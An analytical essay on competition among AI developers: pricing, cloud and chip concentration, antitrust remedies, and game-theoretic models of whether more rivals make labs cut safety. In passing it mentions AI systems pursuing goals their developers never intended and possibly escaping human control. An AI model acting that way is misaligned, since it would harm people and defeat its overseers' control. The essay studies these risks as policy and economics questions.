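Low prices are therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive. When firms sell nearly identical products, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price barely covers running costs, which economists call Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra saw something close to it among AI developers in 2024. In the example above, the price would fall toward $1 and no firm could recover the cost of its model. Investors might cover the losses for a while, but eventually some firms would have to leave the market.

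AI models lack one of the main forces that concentrated platform markets. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User feedback helps developers improve their models, but it isn't the main source of quality, and a smaller firm can keep up if extra data soon stops helping much. Habit matters in both kinds of market because many people stay with the first service they learned to use.

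AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lacked, in which the leader uses its best model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra think this could let the leader dominate the market, provided each advance is not too much harder than the last.

Such a lead grows if each model speeds up research enough to halve the time needed to build the next. Suppose two developers each need 12 months to build their first model, 6 months for the second, 3 months for the third and 6 weeks for the fourth, but one starts three months late. When the late developer finishes its first model, in month 15, the leader is halfway to its second. In month 21 the leader is a whole model ahead, and six weeks later it is one and a half models ahead.

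Yet the follower reaches every stage exactly three months after the leader, so the gap grows in capability but not in time. The delay would grow only if the leader had a further advantage, such as profits that buy more chips, and it would shrink if the follower could copy the leader's work. If each model were also twice as hard to build as the one before, every model would take 12 months and the follower would stay a quarter of a model behind.

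### Suppliers that are also competitors

Their other concern is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of the supply chain, through ownership or exclusive contracts. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains Gemini and builds it into Gmail. Vertical integration can lower costs, since a company that supplies itself doesn't pay another firm's profit margin. But a company that sells computing power to competitors can overcharge them, serve them last or turn them away.

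Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its power over OpenAI to "strangle" it. Microsoft had provided close to $14 billion by 2024 and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, while also developing its own models. Instead, Microsoft gave up the exclusive right in January 2025, and OpenAI now plans to buy Google's TPU chips, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026).

Anthropic relies even more heavily on a competitor, since about $400 billion of its computing commitments involve Google's TPU chips. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so it earns money when Claude does well. This makes Google less likely to cut Anthropic off, but it may also give Google less reason to compete hard for Claude's customers.

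The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google had with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also got access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

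Integration can also affect the companies that use AI. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave them a head start over their competitors. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in software, cybersecurity and finance.

### Are secrets or assets harder to get?

Azoulay and colleagues argue that a newcomer might know how to build an excellent model and still fail. They draw on a 1986 theory by the economist David Teece, in which an inventor's profits depend on how easily others can copy the invention and on who controls the complementary assets needed to make and sell it, such as factories, distribution and reputation. For example, key patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because they have the brands and the distribution.

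Patents offer little protection in AI because researchers published the basic designs and the law often treats software methods as abstract ideas. Secrecy and practical experience offer more, but employees change jobs and competitors reverse-engineer products. In early 2023, Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. By the end of the year, close to 30 percent of new language models from start-ups and universities were built on Llama or models derived directly from it.

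Such leaks make it easier to build a model but not to sell one. Azoulay and colleagues list six assets that a developer also needs:

- computing power for training
- the capacity to serve customers
- expertise in safety and governance
- influence over the benchmarks that buyers use
- training data
- feedback from users

They expected large incumbents' control of these assets to leave newcomers making applications for other companies' models, much as small firms make apps for Apple's and Google's phones.

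Some newcomers have caught up with established developers. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and now has more revenue than OpenAI. One reason is that developers can rent chips, their most expensive asset. According to Epoch AI, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

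Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders with far less computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders in Raschka's December comparison. If Chinese developers learned partly from the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges, they might find it harder to overtake the leaders than to follow them.

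The theory still explains who collects the profits. Anthropic entered the market with money from Google and Amazon, and it now pays cloud companies for most of what it needs. The owners' control of the assets did not keep Anthropic out, but it gave them a share of Anthropic's success.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that could afford to give its models away because it made money elsewhere. By December 2026 the leading open-weight developer was Moonshot, a start-up with investments from Alibaba and Tencent. So open models did not depend on Meta, although large technology companies still helped fund them.

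### Entry, prices and market shares

The OECD counted 47 companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell nearly 80 percent. No developer stayed at the frontier of price and quality for more than a few months at a time. These are signs of strong competition, but a customer's total bill may still rise, because AI agents use far more computation per task than chatbots do.

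Revenue is more concentrated than one would expect from the number of developers. According to You and Bye's figures, Anthropic had about 33 percent of the generative AI market in August 2026 and OpenAI about 20 percent. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if the squares of all firms' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. Anthropic and OpenAI alone contribute about 1,450, so a third company with 19 percent, which could well be Google, would push the total past the threshold.

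These shares are rough, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. That is about 60 percent more than OpenAI's if each company uses its own method, and about 16 percent more if both use Anthropic's. Revenue also understates how much people use open-weight models, which anyone can run without paying the developer.

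Customers move between developers. OpenAI went from first place to second in under three years and has since won back some business. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September 2026, the same quarter in which Anthropic struggled. Market growth probably accounts for part of that increase, so the increase doesn't show how many customers switched.

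The two companies' models are about equally capable. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November, and Parekh's comparison later that month gave OpenAI the same score.

In their earlier draft, Korinek and Vipra predicted a market with two tiers. A few developers at the top would have some power over prices, while many others would compete fiercely to sell less capable models. The market in 2026 looks a lot like this. Customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI more than $100 billion a year even though they could download a model about three months behind. Some may be paying for reliability or support, or may not trust a Chinese model. But many seem to think three months of progress is worth a lot of money, in which case a small technical lead can support a large commercial one.

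### Chips and computing power

Developers may change rank every few months, but nearly all of them depend on the same few suppliers. The table compares the three layers. The chip figures come from the OECD and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), the computing figures from Epoch AI, and the model figures from Korinek and Vipra and from You and Bye.

| Layer | Leading companies | Earlier share | Latest share |
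|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia | 90% of graphics processors (2023) | About 70% of AI chips (May 2026) |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (end of 2025) |
| Models | OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 | 69% of revenue (end of 2023) | Just over half of revenue (August 2026) |

Nvidia's share has probably fallen by less than the table suggests, because the earlier figure covers only graphics processors and the later one covers all AI chips. Its competition comes mostly from its own customers. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Oracle has become the first large cloud company besides Google to offer TPUs. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite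 growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia extending its dominance from training models to running them.

More chip designers would not remove the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain, which is manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and the large cloud companies' custom chips, so a customer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

Computing power is the only layer in the table where the latest share is higher than the earlier one. Google owned the most computing power at the end of 2025, mostly its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Few newcomers could match what the five largest American technology companies spend on capital equipment. That spending was $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

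Cloud customers also rarely switch suppliers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent did so each year. Moving large amounts of data is expensive, and engineers often have to rewrite software they built for one company's cloud. Switching to another AI model can be much easier, particularly for a business that only sends the model text and gets text back.

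### What competition remedies would change

In July 2024 the American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement on AI that named three risks: that a few companies would control the key inputs, that large technology companies would extend their existing power into AI, and that companies would use partnerships to reduce competition. Each remedy under discussion addresses only some of these risks.

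Merger control lets an authority block a deal that would reduce competition, such as a leading developer's purchase of a promising challenger. But companies have found ways to get a start-up's staff and technology without buying it. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger and then cleared it. Korinek and Vipra favour stronger powers to stop deals in advance, because a company can't give back the secrets it has learned. Even strict merger control would not keep a developer in business if it could no longer afford to train models. In the earlier example, blocking the sale of the fifth firm would not lower that firm's costs.

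Access rules would require the owner of a scarce input to supply competitors on fair terms. A cloud company might have to offer independent developers the same prices and waiting times as its own AI division. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes similar duties on some large platforms, known as gatekeepers. Access rules would make it harder for a supplier to force out a competitor, but they would be difficult to enforce when chips are scarce, because some customers would have to wait and a regulator would have to judge whether the queue was fair.

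Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to change suppliers. Developers could adopt a common format for connecting software to models, and cloud companies could drop the fees they charge departing customers, which the EU's Data Act is due to ban from January 2027. Fewer customers would then stay with a supplier out of habit, which would help newcomers. But prices would also move closer to running costs, and developers that could not recover their training costs might leave the market sooner.

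A more drastic remedy is structural separation, which would prohibit a company from operating at several stages of the supply chain. Korinek and Vipra's earlier draft discusses a proposal by Vipra and Sarah Myers West to consider separating model development from cloud services, and cloud services from chip design. Google might then have to give up Gemini, its cloud business or its TPUs. Separation would remove the conflict of interest that access rules try to limit, but it would lose the savings from designing chips and models together.

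Other proposals aim to weaken the feedback that could make a lead grow. Governments could require leading developers to share data or research results, or to give outsiders prompt access to their best models. This would help followers keep up, but sharing data can violate users' privacy, and sharing research can spread dangerous capabilities. Azoulay and colleagues suggest a milder step, which is for the government to coordinate trustworthy tests of models' performance and safety. Buyers could then recognise a good model from an unknown company, which would reduce the advantage established developers get from being well known.

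The OECD warns that acting early could hamper innovation, while acting late could leave a few companies too entrenched to dislodge. The case for waiting is stronger for models, where the leaders still change often, than for cloud computing, where ownership is becoming more concentrated and customers rarely switch providers. Because most developers rent their computing power, fair access to it would probably do more to keep the model market open than rules about the models themselves.

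## Why might racing developers spend less on safety, and does their number matter?

Rules that keep the market for AI models open also keep more developers in the race. Customers benefit, but in several formal models each extra developer makes a catastrophe more likely. In others, more competition makes firms more careful. The formal models differ mostly in who bears the harm when something goes wrong and in what it takes to win.

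Safety work takes chips and staff away from the next model, so developers that invest heavily in it may lose ground to faster rivals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Many of the harms from AI also fall on people outside these companies, such as the victims of AI-made intimate images.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because their AIs never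 get built.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ = 1, dropping all precautions improves a team's position in the race as much as rising from the bottom of the skill range to the top. If µ = 5, dropping them helps only a fifth as much as that rise in skill.

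Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has.
- Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ.
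- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and now its AI is riskier by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams cut safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

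If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care than weaker ones. The equilibrium safety level is s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes mainly from races in which every team is weak.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Its payoff would then be just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as s = Δ/e without provoking a challenge, so the smaller its lead, the less safety it can choose if it wants to stay ahead.

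The table gives the chance of disaster, in percent, from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| | 5 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| | 5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| | 5 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

Going from two teams to five usually raises the danger. But when skill largely determines who wins and each team knows only its own skill, the larger number lowers the danger from 3 percent to 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

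Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, than when they have that knowledge. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals' lowers the two-team risk from 56 to 42 percent in the middle case but raises it from 3 to 10 percent when skill dominates. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. They also see some use for secrecy, although it makes trust harder to build.

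"Information" here means knowing who is ahead. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can see each other stop. Faster news of a stop generally helps in that model, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice. Publishing benchmark scores and verifying a pause are both forms of transparency, but they could have opposite effects on a race.

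### The same chips, split more ways

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team has its own capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When the same total resources are split among more firms in this model, more of them go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

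Suppose an industry has 100 chips. One firm that owns them all might use 40 for speed and 60 for safety. If four firms own 25 chips each, each firm might use 15 for speed and 10 for safety because it worries about the other three. The industry then uses 60 chips for speed and 40 for safety. These numbers are invented, but the shift from safety to speed matches the result.

Assuming a fixed pool of chips is reasonable for a merger or a breakup, which changes who owns the chips but not how many there are. It is less reasonable for a new entrant such as xAI, which brought its own investors and built its own data centres.

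The most surprising result is that, above a critical number of firms, firms still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 30 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and AGI leads to catastrophe with probability 40 percent. The winner can expect 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100 = −22. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −40, since it still suffers any catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. So no firm gains by dropping out, although every firm would prefer that nobody raced.

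That might explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. The University of Chicago's public policy school notes in a summary of the research that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). Requests for regulation could be sincere and still serve the firm's interests.

More computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety also depends on the critical number. Extra computing power makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can pursue more of both speed and safety, and more dangerous when there are many. Chip restrictions could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of what an antitrust authority would normally do.

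Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic about what one firm can do alone. If it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too.

### The price of a month's delay

A developer can also make the race more dangerous without cutting its safety budget, because safety research needs time as well as money. In Gan's model of this problem, each lab always spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and chooses only how much to spend on research into more capable models. The race covers the takeoff, which ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

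With the baseline numbers, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. But delay also prolongs exposure to the systems already in use. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. V is highest for labs that are moving fast. If nobody learned anything from safety research, V would be negative, and neither a racing lab nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down.

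Three other quantities matter. The discount rate r is what a lab loses by receiving its profits a month later. The prize share π is the part of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner. The contest sensitivity κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning. When one of N labs considers another month of delay, it compares the following:

- The industry's hazard falls by only V/N, because the other labs don't slow down.
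- The lab loses r by waiting.
- It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N, because its N − 1 rivals now have better odds of winning the prize.

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or equivalently, if V is at least **Nr + κ(N − 1)π**.

If a common rule makes every lab slow down by a month, the hazard falls by the full V and no lab's odds change. The hurdle is then just **r**, the only loss from the delay.

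Gan's baseline has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A racing lab's hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table shows how the higher hurdle affects the takeoff.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
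| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Each new lab raises the hurdle because it reduces every other lab's share of the danger and adds a rival whose prize the others can take. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Four labs already spend 95 percent of their computing power on research, the most they can after spending on safety, so a fifth lab can't make them go faster.

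The common rule is much more drastic than it sounds, because at 0.06 percent of computing power, research almost stops and the takeoff lasts nearly six years. A rule that could cause at most a year's delay would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed both the 50 percent research share and the size of the prize. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes three labs spend exactly 50 percent. The model therefore can't show that labs race, but it does show that they would need a large advantage from arriving early to race that fast. A year's head start would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

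The result depends most on the assumption that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. If it were 25 percent, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk in surveys is 5 to 10 percent, though they weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. If the chance at full speed were below about 12 percent, the calibration would fail, because labs would exceed the 50 percent share even if speed won them no prize.

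A lower risk also means that the contest for the prize explains less of the racing. In the baseline, removing the contest would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Making each lab count all the danger its research adds, while leaving the contest in place, would reduce it only to 33 percent. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so the share attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, that share is 65 percent in the baseline and 44 percent in the lower-risk case.

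The model also leaves out customers, so a lab loses no revenue when it takes computing power away from them. This makes racing look cheaper than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI would have much to lose by serving their customers badly for 18 months. Gan keeps each lab's research share constant throughout the takeoff, which rules out equilibria like those in Fudenberg and Koh, where rivals hold back because each can respond to the other.

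### Three ways to slow the labs down

Suppose one of Gan's three labs adopts the coordinated pace alone, cutting its research to 0.06 percent. Its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. That drop is about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. One lab's restraint therefore helps, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found, but much less than a common rule would.

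When one lab slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's value, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is three times with three labs and eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. In a crowded race, a modest pledge by one lab to slow down might therefore make the others go faster.

A requirement to spend more on safety has a similar problem. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would shift computing power from customers to research, raising research's share to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent with a common limit on speed as well. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, racing labs again speed up and lose roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

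The third option is open publication. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. A lab that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it would gain no advantage. It would also make every lab's AI more dangerous, so it would weigh the extra danger just as the industry as a whole would. In this ideal case, labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing a limit on their research.

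Actual publication falls short of this. Even a short delay gives the publisher a head start, and labs can keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read the findings too. The model also covers only the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers never intended, not the danger that people will misuse what the labs publish. Releasing a finished AI model's weights is an even weaker step, because the developer has already benefited from the research behind it.

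### Could two rivals be worse than five?

Gan's result about the number of labs depends on how much danger each new lab adds. In the baseline, each of N labs carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so at a given speed five labs are no more dangerous than two. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the labs' incentives, but it also means that each new lab reduces the share of the hazard for which the others are responsible.

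If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, newcomers reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize but no longer weaken its reason to be careful. The hurdle then peaks at 8.3 percent with three labs and falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Each lab in a larger group does slightly less research, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations because there are more labs.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets a stronger reversal. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the player a stronger competitor, but a catastrophe hits everyone if any player goes past some unknown threshold, so only the least restricted technology matters for safety. If x is a player's looseness, its chance of winning is x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive an advantage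 is.

When N developers are level, one that slightly relaxes its safety standards raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N². This factor is 0.25 with two developers and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage matters less against more rivals. The extra harm it can expect to suffer hardly shrinks as rivals are added, because it creates all of the extra danger and a catastrophe is equally bad for it however many others are harmed. Two developers are therefore the worst case, although a single developer would be safer than any of these groups.

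The result also requires that players fear a catastrophe more than they value winning. If the keenest player values victory more than it fears catastrophe, three players are more reckless than two under Polborn's formula. If looser restrictions give a big enough advantage, everyone drops all restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

In Polborn's model, the most eager player alone determines how cautious the whole group can be, because the others can't protect themselves by being careful while it races ahead. Polborn treats the players' preferences as given. But if new entrants' preferences vary, each entrant adds another chance of getting an unusually reckless player, and this risk could easily outweigh the benefit of having more players.

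Polborn also co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda in which more firms make the race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because firms in that paper divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, while the only downside of restrictions in the earlier one is lost competitive strength.

### When accidents cost the careless firm money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Tsoy assumes that one upstream provider sells access to a language model and m downstream firms build competing products on it. When a product fails, the firm that sold it faces fines or a damaged reputation.

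The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add safety training with its own data before competing for customers. Accidents become rarer as a product's safety data increases, at a rate that depends on a number β.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals, so it can sell more and take some of their customers. Because each firm ignores what its rivals lose, competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profits. But in Gan's model, the same desire to take business from rivals makes labs go faster.

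How much more firms invest depends on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ between 0 and 1. When firms add training of their own, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, each of two competing products has about 15 percent more safety data behind it than would maximize the firms' joint profits. With five products, the excess is 53 percent.

Yet with five products, each has 17 percent less safety data than with two. A firm in a crowded market sells and earns less, so it has less to protect. In Tsoy's model, competition raises safety investment only compared with what a cartel of the same firms would choose, and adding firms reduces what each one invests.

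The provider, by contrast, invests more in safety when it has more customers, because its safety training improves every product built on its model. With enough customers, it may do all the safety work itself. But bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy models a single provider, which is the role a frontier developer plays, so the competition in the model is among that developer's customers. The model does not show what happens when several developers compete with one another. Tsoy also explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The result therefore does not rebut Gan.

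### Three assumptions behind the disagreement

The table compares the five models.

| | What helps a competitor win | Who bears the harm | What more competitors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability and skipped precautions | Every team | Usually raise the risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Reaching AGI first | Every firm, even those that drop out | Raise the risk, for the same total resources |
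| Gan | Arriving early | Every lab | Raise the total risk, but may make each lab slower |
| Polborn | Fewer restrictions | Every player | Lower the risk beyond two players, if catastrophe outweighs the prize |
| Tsoy | Lower costs, including fewer accidents | The firm whose product fails | Lower each firm's own investment, but raise the provider's |

The most important difference is who bears the harm. A firm that pays for its own accidents gains an advantage over rivals by preventing them, but preventing a catastrophe that would ruin every firm gives it no such advantage, because its rivals benefit just as much. None of the catastrophe models includes outsiders' losses. Even Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint value, so labs following it could still move too fast for everyone else's good.

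Whether customers can judge a model's safety matters almost as much. A travel agency will hear about it if its chatbot gives bad advice, and it can change suppliers. But it can't tell whether its supplier has tested the next model for signs that it might escape human control. Independent tests could reveal some of these differences between developers, and a developer might then win business by being careful. The tests would help less with a system that a developer uses only internally, because such a system has no customers to lose.

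The models also differ in how much of the prize goes to whoever is first. In Gan's baseline, making early arrival half as decisive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 49 percent, while removing one of the three labs would lower it to 53 percent. So a policy that made it easier for customers to switch to a later, better AI model might reduce the risk as much as a merger, without giving any developer more market power.

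Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early. When being first is worth little, firms may wait too long because they can learn from a rival's experience. Premature deployment becomes more likely when firms use similar technology, as the leading AI developers do.

A frontier developer faces both kinds of competition at once. In the market for chatbots and coding tools, it can lose customers within days when its products fail. In the race to automate AI research, it may gain a lasting lead by finishing first, and the worst harm would fall on everyone. It could therefore spend more each year on making its products reliable and less on preventing a loss of control, and its total safety budget would not show the change.

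## When would rivals slow down of their own accord?

AI developers share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin them all. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that most conflicts mix opposed interests with common ones. Two nuclear powers each want the upper hand, but neither wants a nuclear war, and what each should do depends on what it expects from the other. Selfish rivals might therefore hold back even if they dislike each other and no government forces them to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two AI firms would hold back.

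### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research also advances, at a fixed rate g that is slower than a firm's full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold there is a risk, which can grow as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

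Until then, developing at full speed makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, which means going at full speed in every situation, with pacing, in which a firm's speed depends on where the firms stand. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other advance together at speed g if they are at the safety threshold, and pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above it. A firm that has fallen behind races until it draws level, while the leader decides whether and when to wait.

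Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. The hazard may rise during the race, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Each racing firm is then worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times its current profit. Pacing is at least as good for both if

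r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), or more simply, **λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**.

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. Slowing down together is worthwhile if the danger it avoids is at least that large.

If we take the unit of time in one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples to be ten years, full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and the effective hazard is 9 percent a year. If both firms pace, each is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. If both race, each is worth 1/(0.30 + 0.09 − 0.10), or about 3.4 years. Both would be better off pacing, because the 9 percent hazard exceeds the 5 percentage points of annual growth they would give up.

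### Why both outcomes can last

Those two firms might still race. If one firm expects the other to race whatever happens, slowing down lowers its growth by 10 percentage points a year, because its own progress halves while its rival's continues. Slowing down also avoids a 9 percent hazard, but only while the firm stays ahead, since the danger depends on the more capable firm. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had never slowed.

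If each firm expects the other to pace, neither gains by breaking away. A firm that sped up would find its rival racing to keep level, and both would end up with the lower value of a race. The cutoff for racing to be an equilibrium is therefore different from the cutoff for pacing to be one:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
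| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other. Fiercer rivalry also lowers the first cutoff, because more of what a firm gains by racing comes at its rival's expense and cancels out when both race. So fierce rivals have more to gain from slowing down together, but they could also get stuck in a race over a wider range.

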